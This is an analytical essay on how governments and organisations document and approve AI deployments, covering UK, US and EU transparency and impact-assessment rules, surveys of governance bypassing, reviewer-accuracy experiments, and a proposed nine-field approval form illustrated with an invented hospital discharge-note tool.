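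The UK government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) has existed since 2022, and in February 2024 the government announced that it would become compulsory for central departments. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) set out which organisations and tools this covered. Departments were slow to comply. In May 2025, Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) announced 26 new records from central departments and their associated bodies, and ten from devolved and local government. The register held only 59 systems when the Open Government Partnership wrote about the scheme. The Partnership attributed the low number partly to the amount of data that departments had to search through.

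By the end of 2025, departments had published records for all the tools they had identified as in scope in March, and the total later reached 125. This is an improvement, but the target did not cover departments' associated public bodies, and a department could meet it even if it had failed to identify some of its tools.

The number of records also doesn't show how informative they are. One covers the Met Office's weather-forecasting supercomputer, and another covers a tool that helps inspectors decide which vehicle-testing garages to visit. A vague record of the second would matter more, since a garage owner might want to know why inspectors keep coming. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows departments to withhold details that might harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people game the system. For example,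 if the inspection tool's record explained exactly what triggers a visit, dishonest garages could avoid being inspected.

The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that in March 2026 the government studied how well the records increased public understanding and trust. Understanding is worth measuring, but trust is a risky target because a reassuring record with few facts might increase trust too.

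Since February 2025, Australian government bodies have had to publish a statement on how they use AI. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that a study led by the University of Sydney found many of these statements hard to find or not meaningfully informative. The study shows that agencies can meet a publication requirement without telling readers much, but it is only indirect evidence about forms for approving a single system, because the statements cover an agency's use of AI in general.

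### Signatures and waivers in US agencies

US federal agencies have stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on things such as people's rights, safety or access to services. The rules are in a memorandum called M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment covering:

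- its purpose and expected benefit, compared with existing processes;
- the quality and suitability of the data and model;
- possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, with planned safeguards;
- when and how the agency will reassess it;
- costs and expected savings;
- the results of an independent review;
- the signature of the person accepting the risk.

The independent reviewer works for the agency but must not have helped develop the system. The reviewer looks for concerns and gaps, and the person who signs must receive any comments. This review resembles OpenAI's dissent report, although the memorandum doesn't require the development team to reply or the reviewer to argue against deployment.

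A signature makes one person answerable for the decision, but it doesn't prove that they read the assessment. The memorandum encourages agencies to choose a signatory who is accountable for the results the AI is meant to deliver. Such a person should understand what happens if the system fails, but they have a reason to want it launched.

Agencies have several legitimate ways to avoid some or all of these requirements. An official can argue in writing that a particular system is not high-impact, even if the memorandum presumes that its use is. A pilot can go ahead without the usual safeguards if it is small, short and certified by the agency's chief AI officer. That officer can also waive a requirement after deciding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must renew each waiver every year, and the agency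 must report it to the Office of Management and Budget and publish a summary.

These conditions make it hard to grant a waiver quietly. However, under the memorandum, the chief AI officer must also "champion" the agency's AI goals, so the same person decides on exceptions and promotes AI. Agencies can set stricter standards for themselves. The National Archives, for example, allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

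Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the AI. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop reporters contacted 28 of them and read their published lists of AI uses. The table gives some of the results.

| Agency | What it reported or published |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; withdrew four others from deployment |
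| Labor | One high-impact use; said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| NASA | One high-impact use, with no completed independent review and monitoring still in development |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
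| Energy | Reclassified two Microsoft Copilot products as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Commerce, Transportation | No updated list |

Some systems did stop, which is better evidence that review affected decisions than completed forms would be. The evidence is still weak, because an agency might have planned to retire a system anyway. FedScoop also couldn't tell from these lists how often someone had returned an impact assessment for more work.

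The reclassifications are harder to interpret. Office software like Copilot is often just a writing aid, so Energy may have been right to conclude that it wasn't the main basis for important decisions. But an agency facing a deadline has an incentive to reach that conclusion, because it exempts the software from the independent review that might have challenged the conclusion.

A separate field for each requirement can reveal gaps that a one-line summary would hide. A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact system had the proper guardrails, but NASA's own list showed that two of them were incomplete. Veterans Affairs filled in 810 fields, but that number doesn't show whether the answers were specific or whether staff had pasted the same sentence into many of them.

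Few agencies used waivers. The Energy Department's chief AI officer waived the independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology expects waivers to become more common as agencies develop their approach.

The missing lists may matter more than the incomplete ones. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and compare the images with a biometric database. Without an updated list, the public couldn't check whether the department had met the requirements for the app, one of the government's most controversial uses of AI.

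### Simplified documentation in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, companies must prepare technical documentation for a high-risk AI system before putting it on the market. According to the legislative alert service BILL, a 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI lets small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones called "small mid-caps", write a simplified version using a form from the European Commission.

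The European Parliament approved the amendment in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. It became law on 8 July and took effect on 27 July, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that the amendment also postponed parts of the AI Act to give time for the necessary standards and support. It is therefore too early to learn much from an audit of completed forms.

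The Canadian and US rules require more when a system could do more harm, whereas this concession depends on the size of the company. A company with five employees could sell software that screens job applicants for large employers, and its mistakes could affect many thousands of people. Simplified documentation may save the company money, but the company's small size does not reduce the risk to applicants.

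There is a good argument for the concession, though. Full documentation costs a small company proportionally more, and it might hire a consultant to write hundreds of generic pages, as some contractors did for military safety cases. A short form could be more useful if, like the drug facts box, it gives the numbers people need, such as how often the system fails and for whom.

The amended Act also requires a company to document its reasoning if it concludes that a system in a listed high-risk category is not itself high-risk. As with reclassification in the US, that record may be the most important document for an inspector to read, because it gives the company's reasons for not producing a fuller one.

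### Thirty days to examine a frontier model

Governments can also limit how long a review takes. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order signed on 2 June, required the government to design a voluntary framework for examining the models with the strongest hacking abilities. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they planned to release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify.

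Thirty days is plenty of time to read even a very long system card, but testing the model can take much longer. Thirty days is also a maximum, so officials might get only a week.

The arrangement still has a major advantage over the forms, because officials can test the model instead of relying on the developer's description, and might find flaws that the developer missed or left out. But outsiders can't tell how thorough the tests are. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and had not published it by October, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear even which models the framework covered.

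Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system, although the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. Conner argues this at greater length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the government had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. Conner thinks no company would feel free to refuse after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the order as creating an involuntary approval system in practice.

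According to Just Security, the order created no compulsory licence, and the administration couldn't have created one without authority from an existing law or a new act of Congress. An attempt to do so without that authority would quickly fail in court.

These arguments are mostly compatible, since one is about companies' behaviour and the other about the law. In practice, the government seems to have acted as an approver for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI held back the full launch until officials agreed. A formal licensing law might at least define what officials must examine, how they must explain a refusal and how a company can appeal. Without published rules, outsiders cannot judge whether the 12 days between the limited launch and the reported approval involved careful testing or just waiting for a decision.

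### When people skip the form

The main argument against more demanding forms is that people will avoid them. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported in October that 47% of AI decision-makers knew their organisation had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster. The figure comes from a survey that the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) published in September.

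*EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) covered 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth over $1 billion. 98% said their company had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% admitted that it couldn't detect unauthorised AI agents in its own systems. The 47% is the share of respondents who knew of at least one bypass, not the share of deployments that skipped review. With a random sample of this size, it would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

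Among surveyed companies that had put deployments through a formal assurance review, 92% found problems, and the reviews changed some decisions. This suggests that review is worth doing, but the figure doesn't show how serious the problems were or how many the reviewers missed. Jackson and McLain (2026) present the survey in *AI governance has entered its next phase* for EY's assurance business, which has an interest in the result because it sells such reviews.

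In a separate poll of technology companies that EY (2026) published in March, 85% of leaders put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting, and 52% of department-level AI projects had no formal approval or oversight. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026), published in November, describes a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software. In that survey, 96% of respondents said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one project.

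These surveys show that delays and bypassing are common, but not that longer forms cause more bypassing, because none of them compared teams that use long forms with teams that use short ones. People may skip a review for reasons that a shorter form would do little to change, such as waiting weeks for a committee, expecting a refusal, or not knowing the review exists.

A lighter review can catch more serious flaws overall than a demanding one if fewer projects bypass it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a demanding review catches 40% of serious flaws but only half of projects go through it, while a lighter review catches 25% and nine-tenths of projects go through it. If flaws are equally common in all the projects, the demanding review catches 20% of them overall and the lighter one 22.5%. The result changes if the riskiest projects are the ones that skip review, in which case an organisation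 would gain more by finding unreviewed systems than by shortening the form.

Making the official exceptions easy to find could also help. A US agency that waives a requirement has to give its reasons in writing and reconsider them every year, whereas a company team that skips review may leave no record to check.

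## What an AI deployment approval document should contain

An approver who doesn't skip the review still has to look closely at the document. Psychologists, software engineers and medical journals have run experiments on what makes people examine something more carefully. None of the experiments described here involved approving an AI system, but several tested professionals doing their usual kind of work. Some also counted the faults people found, which the consent-form trials did not do.

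### Having to justify a decision

Making approvers answer for their decisions can encourage care, but whether it does seems to depend on when they start thinking about their reasons and whom they have to convince. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four disputed policies, including capital punishment. Some answered anonymously, while others expected to justify their opinions to another participant whose views were liberal, conservative or unknown. Some wrote down their thoughts before taking a position and others afterwards.

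Raters scored these thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity. People scored higher if they considered several sides of an issue and how these were connected.

| Whom they expected to answer to | Wrote thoughts first | Took a position first |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People's thinking was most complex when they had not yet taken a position and did not know their listener's views. Having to defend a position they had already taken made their thinking simpler. People who knew their listener's views and wrote down their thoughts before stating their opinions also shifted those opinions towards the listener's. An executive who announces a launch before writing down the reasons will therefore probably write a defence of it. However, thinking in a complex way about capital punishment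 is different from finding a fault in a document, and even the best group scored low.

In a 1999 review of such research, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people more self-critical mainly when they learn about it before forming an opinion and will answer to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know and who is interested in accuracy and in how they reached the decision. Tetlock still said in an interview with Beck (2017) that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" had this effect. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, which covers 266 experiments, reports many benefits for individual decisions but cautions that the findings don't always apply to public administration.

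*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) suggests why the benefits might not carry over from experiments to workplaces. Most experimenters did not tell participants which procedures their evaluators would approve of, so participants had to find a defensible approach themselves. Employees often know the approved procedure and can follow it even when it is defective. They may also know what their managers want to hear. In *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising agency staff, accountability sometimes led staff to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information.

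In the most relevant test of written reasons, Liu (2018, *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*) gave some judges in China an irrelevant detail about a defendant that was likely to provoke an emotional reaction. The detail affected judges significantly less when they had to write down their reasons before deciding than when they decided immediately. A compulsory period of deliberation had a similar effect, so much of the benefit may come from stopping to think. Delegating the writing, as some judges do to their clerks, reinforced the bias.

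These results support asking approvers to write their own reasons instead of signing a paragraph the product team drafted. But good written reasons don't guarantee a good decision. *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) reports other experiments with Chinese judges, which found that judges could use legal techniques to rationalise decisions influenced by improper factors.

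### Faults in the last file

Before programmers add a change to a program, a colleague usually reviews the altered files, which most review software lists alphabetically. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether the order of the files affects which bugs people find. They gave 106 people, mostly software developers, five files to review, with one bug in the first file and a different one in the last. They randomly chose which bug came first for each person, and did not tell participants that there were any bugs.

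| Planted bug | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| A discount rule that skipped one type of customer | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| A missing command that led to the wrong shipping cost | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the discount bug was statistically significant, but the difference for the shipping bug could easily be due to chance. Fregnan and colleagues describe the first result as 64% lower odds of finding the bug. Odds compare the number of people who found it with the number who didn't, here 18 to 32 against 34 to 22. The share of people who found it fell by less, about two-fifths.

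Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.58 minutes and the last for 6.09. Each file had only 44 to 63 lines, so position can matter even in a fairly short document. Nearly three-quarters of participants thought the position of the discount bug had not affected whether they found it, which is a reason not to rely on reviewers' own accounts of how evenly they read.

The pattern in real projects is weaker. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 code changes and found that 56.7% of the files listed first were later involved in fixing a bug, compared with 61.5% of those listed 30th. The order was not randomised, so other differences between the files may explain some of the gap. The rate was lowest for changes to about ten files and higher for much smaller and much larger changes.

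Files that received more comments were no less likely to be involved in later bug fixes. Perhaps reviewers comment more on difficult files, but the result suggests that an organisation shouldn't judge its approvers by how many comments they make.

### How many planted errors experts find

Medical journals ask outside experts, called peer reviewers, to look for problems in a paper before publication. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) analysed a trial with 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. Each reviewer received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors planted in it. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Although they knew this kind of document well, they missed on average at least two-thirds of the major errors in each paper.

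Reviewers in a BMJ training trial spent an average of 108.5 minutes on a paper without training and 116.9 minutes with it, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, so lack of time does not obviously explain the errors they missed. Training also did little for accuracy. Of the ten trials covered by Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, only one measured error detection, and its trained reviewers found 3.25 errors out of nine, compared with 2.7 for untrained reviewers. Emails reminding reviewers to use a checklist probably made little or no difference to how completely papers reported their methods and results.

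A tool that takes reviewers through a list of specific points seems more promising. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes a study in which 119 researchers who had never reviewed a report of a randomised trial each assessed one with an online tool, after completing a training module. They correctly judged an average of 6.39 out of nine points about whether the paper reported important information properly, compared with 5.03 for the usual peer reviewers. The comparison probably favoured the newcomers, because the tool directed them to the points being scored. But the tool did help inexperienced people notice missing information, and missing information is the main danger of a compressed approval document.

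### The nine fields

These results favour a layered document with fixed fields, the most serious information near the top, and a space the approver must fill in. The table describes the short front part. Fields labelled "evidence" are supported by experiments on other kinds of decisions, and those labelled "judgement" are based on past accidents, existing practice or common sense.

| Field | What it should contain | Basis |
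|---|---|---|
| Decision and scope | What the approver is allowing, for whom and until when | Judgement |
| Worst credible failure | The most serious harm that could realistically happen, and how | Judgement, with some evidence for putting it near the top |
| Test results | Number of failures and number of tests, including for groups at higher risk | Evidence for giving figures, judgement for the choice of groups |
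| What was not tested | People, conditions and types of misuse that the tests left out | Judgement, with some evidence that set questions reveal omissions |
| Residual risk | The harm still expected after safeguards, who would suffer it and who accepts it | Judgement |
| Strongest objection | A critic's argument against approval and the team's answer | Judgement |
| Conditions | Limits on use, monitoring, and the result that would trigger withdrawal | Judgement |
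| Links | The exact page or file that supports each statement | Judgement |
| Approver's reasons | The approver's own explanation, written before the decision | Evidence |

The document should state the decision and its scope, because approvers cannot tell whether a test is relevant until they know how people will use the system. Many analysts could not work out from a standard model card what the model did. With a clear scope, staff can also see when they need a new approval, for example if they start using a drafting tool to recommend treatments.

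The document should describe the **worst credible failure** as a sequence of events, because a label such as "medication safety" gives the approver little to question. Haddon-Cave wanted safety documents to be proportionate to the risks, so the description should be longer for a possible death than for a minor inconvenience.

**Test results.** The drug facts box trials showed that people can make better choices when they get usable numbers. The number of tests matters as much as the number of failures. A system with no failures in 20 tests could still have a true failure rate of almost 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With no failures in 2,000 tests, the upper limit is about 0.15%. The team should choose which groups to report results for before testing, or it may report only the flattering ones.

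**What was not tested.** Columbia's managers did not know that nobody had tested the engineers' model on such large debris. A separate field gives engineers an obvious place to list such gaps. If they write "nothing", the approver should be suspicious, since no set of tests covers everything.

**Residual risk.** The person who accepts a risk is often not the person it would harm. Naming both in the approval document makes it harder for an executive to treat a danger to patients as an ordinary business risk.

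The document should contain the **strongest objection** to the deployment, written by someone outside the team in their own words, as in OpenAI's dissent reports. The approver then sees at least one argument against the launch, even if everyone in the meeting knows the chief executive supports it. Researchers have not yet tested whether this leads people who approve AI deployments to find more faults.

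**Conditions.** Before launch, the team should set the conditions for withdrawing the system, because it has less reason then to explain away a bad result. The document also has to name someone with the authority to switch the system off.

A link to the full document cannot make up for leaving the main risk out of the summary, since very few people in the mutual fund experiment asked for the full prospectus. Links still help a reviewer who doubts a figure, provided they lead to the right page instead of the start of a 200-page file.

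The document should give the approver's reasons, including the fact that came closest to changing their mind. Approvers should write these reasons before they announce a decision and, if possible, before they learn what their superiors want. Having an assistant or an AI model draft them would probably remove much of the benefit, given how delegation affected the judges.

### Length, stakes and novelty

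The length of the front part should depend on how much harm the system could do and how different it is from systems the organisation already understands. No experiment has established the right lengths, but these two factors are a reasonable starting point.

| | Familiar system and use | New system or use |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Half a page and one reviewer | One page and one reviewer with relevant expertise |
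| High stakes | Two pages, with recent changes clearly marked, and a reviewer who checks that the old evidence still applies | Three or four pages, an independent critic, and named reviewers for each part of the full evidence |

Four pages of 400 words each take less than seven minutes to read at Brysbaert's average speed. That leaves most of a half-hour meeting for questions, so limiting the document for a dangerous new system to one page gains little. In the stroke trial, readers understood the medium consent form better than the short one. If a serious risk does not fit, the writer should add a paragraph.

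Novelty matters because it makes old evidence less reliable. A supplier might replace the model inside a familiar tool, or a hospital might start using the tool on children, and nothing on the screen would change. Someone outside the team should decide which cell of the table applies and treat any risk question the team can't answer as a reason for more review. The scoring of Canada's questionnaire does the opposite.

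### Example: discharge notes at a hospital

Suppose a hospital wants an AI tool to draft discharge notes, which tell patients what medicines to take at home. All the details here are invented. Pharmacists check 1,000 test notes and find medication errors in 12 of them. The project team gives the medical director this summary:

> In tests on 1,000 discharge notes, the tool was 98.8% correct.

The percentage is right if "correct" means free of medication errors. But nine of the errors were among 150 kidney patients and three were among the other 850. The team could have written this instead:

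> Medication errors: kidney patients 9/150 (6%), others 3/850 (0.35%).

The second version is two words shorter, and the medical director can see from it that the tool made errors 17 times as often for kidney patients. If the 12 errors had fallen at random, the chance of nine or more being among kidney patients would have been less than 1 in 100,000. The difference also has a plausible medical explanation, because many drugs leave the body through the kidneys and these patients often need different doses. Because the group is small, the true error rate for kidney patients could be anywhere from about 3% to 11%.

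The 98.8% figure also depends on the mix of patients. With the same mix and 20,000 discharges a year, the hospital could expect errors in about 240 drafts, 180 of them for kidney patients. Excluding kidney patients would avoid three-quarters of these errors while keeping the tool for 85% of patients. A director who saw only the first summary would have no reason to consider excluding them.

A completed front page might look like this:

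| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and scope | Doctors on general adult wards may use the tool for six months, except for kidney patients. A doctor must check and sign every note. |
| Worst credible failure | A doctor trusts a wrong draft, and the patient takes a fatal dose at home. |
| Test results | Medication errors: kidney patients 9/150 (6%), others 3/850 (0.35%). |
| What was not tested | Whether doctors notice errors in the drafts, and how many errors they make without the tool. |
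| Residual risk | Errors in three or four of every 1,000 drafts before the doctor's check, and possibly as many as ten. Patients bear this risk and the medical director accepts it. |
| Strongest objection | Chief pharmacist: "Doctors will stop checking once the drafts look reliable." Team: weekly checks should detect this but won't prevent it. |
| Conditions | Pharmacists check 100 random signed notes a week. If three or more contain medication errors, the chief pharmacist suspends the tool. |
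| Links | Test plan, page 4; list of all 12 errors; pharmacist's full objection. |
| Approver's reasons | "I nearly refused because nobody has tested whether doctors catch the errors. The weekly checks and the exclusion of kidney patients persuaded me to allow a trial." |

This takes about a minute to read and gives the director several things to question. For example, excluding kidney patients could do harm if doctors make more mistakes than the tool when writing those patients' notes. The hospital would have to compare the two error rates before making the exclusion permanent.

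The director might also ask how well the withdrawal trigger works. If 0.35% of signed notes contain errors, the trigger would suspend the tool by chance about once every three and a half years. If the rate rose to 6%, the first weekly check would trigger a suspension more than nine times out of ten. But at 1%, a suspension would take about three months on average. If the director finds that too slow, pharmacists will have to check more notes.

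### How an organisation could test its own review

*Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* suggests calibrating journal reviewers on test manuscripts. An organisation could do the same with its approvers. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes a way to prepare the material, which was to introduce ten deliberate errors into each of five published papers, including breaches of reporting guidelines. A test of AI approvals could work like this:

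1. Specialists take old proposals that the approvers have not seen and plant faults in the full evidence. They record how serious each one is. Some faults should be omissions, such as missing results for a vulnerable group.
2. People who don't know about the faults turn each proposal into a one-page summary and a layered document. They write these as they would for a real approval.
3. The organisation randomly assigns the summary, the layered document or the full report to each approver. An approver can see several formats but should never see the same proposal twice.
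4. The specialists vary whether a fault comes early or late in the full report. They also include some sound proposals, because an approver who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.
5. Approvers get the same amount of time as usual. Afterwards, the organisation tells them about the faults and makes sure that nobody uses a test proposal for a real deployment.

For every serious fault, the organisation should record whether the approval document stated it, whether the approver opened the page it was on, whether they recognised the problem, and whether they refused approval or demanded a change. The organisation could then use measured rates instead of invented probabilities in the formula for catching a flaw. The records would also show which step needs fixing. If the documents leave out most of the faults, for instance, training the approvers will not help much.

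The main difficulty is getting enough data. Suppose approvers catch 30% of serious faults with one format and 50% with another. The organisation would need about 93 independent judgements for each format to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, and more if the same few people made many of the judgements. A small company could run the test over a year or pool its results with others. Even a few planted faults could reveal a serious weakness, such as a committee that misses all of them.

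The same method could test individual fields. Half the approvers could write their reasons before deciding and half afterwards, or only half could receive the strongest objection. If a field changes neither the faults approvers find nor their decisions, the organisation has a good reason to drop it.

### Would this slow deployment or become box-ticking?

Gathering this information takes time, and delaying a useful system can do harm. If the hospital's tool gave doctors more time with patients, a six-month delay would deprive patients of that time. But completing the front page should be quick if the team has already done the tests. If the team has to spend weeks finding out how the tool performs for kidney patients, most of the delay comes from missing evidence, and a shorter document would only make it harder to notice that the evidence is missing.

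The organisation can limit the delay by keeping low-stakes approvals to half a page, allowing small trials with strict conditions, and setting a deadline for the reviewers. If the reviewers miss the deadline, the deployment should not be approved automatically, because that would give the team a reason to send a long document late.

The more serious objection is that filling in the document could become box-ticking. Patil and colleagues describe how accountability for following a process can degenerate into a bureaucratic ritual. A team could paste the same worst failure into every document, and an approver could write "benefits outweigh risks" every time. Results from peer review suggest that reminding people to use a checklist does little, but that set questions can help when reviewers have to answer each one.

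A field is harder to fill in without thinking if it requires something specific to the system, such as the number of kidney patients in the test or the name of the person who can switch it off. An organisation could also pick approved documents at random and ask their approvers, without notice, to explain the main risk and the strongest objection. Teams must be able to write "we don't know" without automatic rejection, or they will learn to write something vague instead. None of this will stop someone determined to mislead the approver, so for high-stakes systems a reviewer from outside the team should check the most important figures against the original test records.
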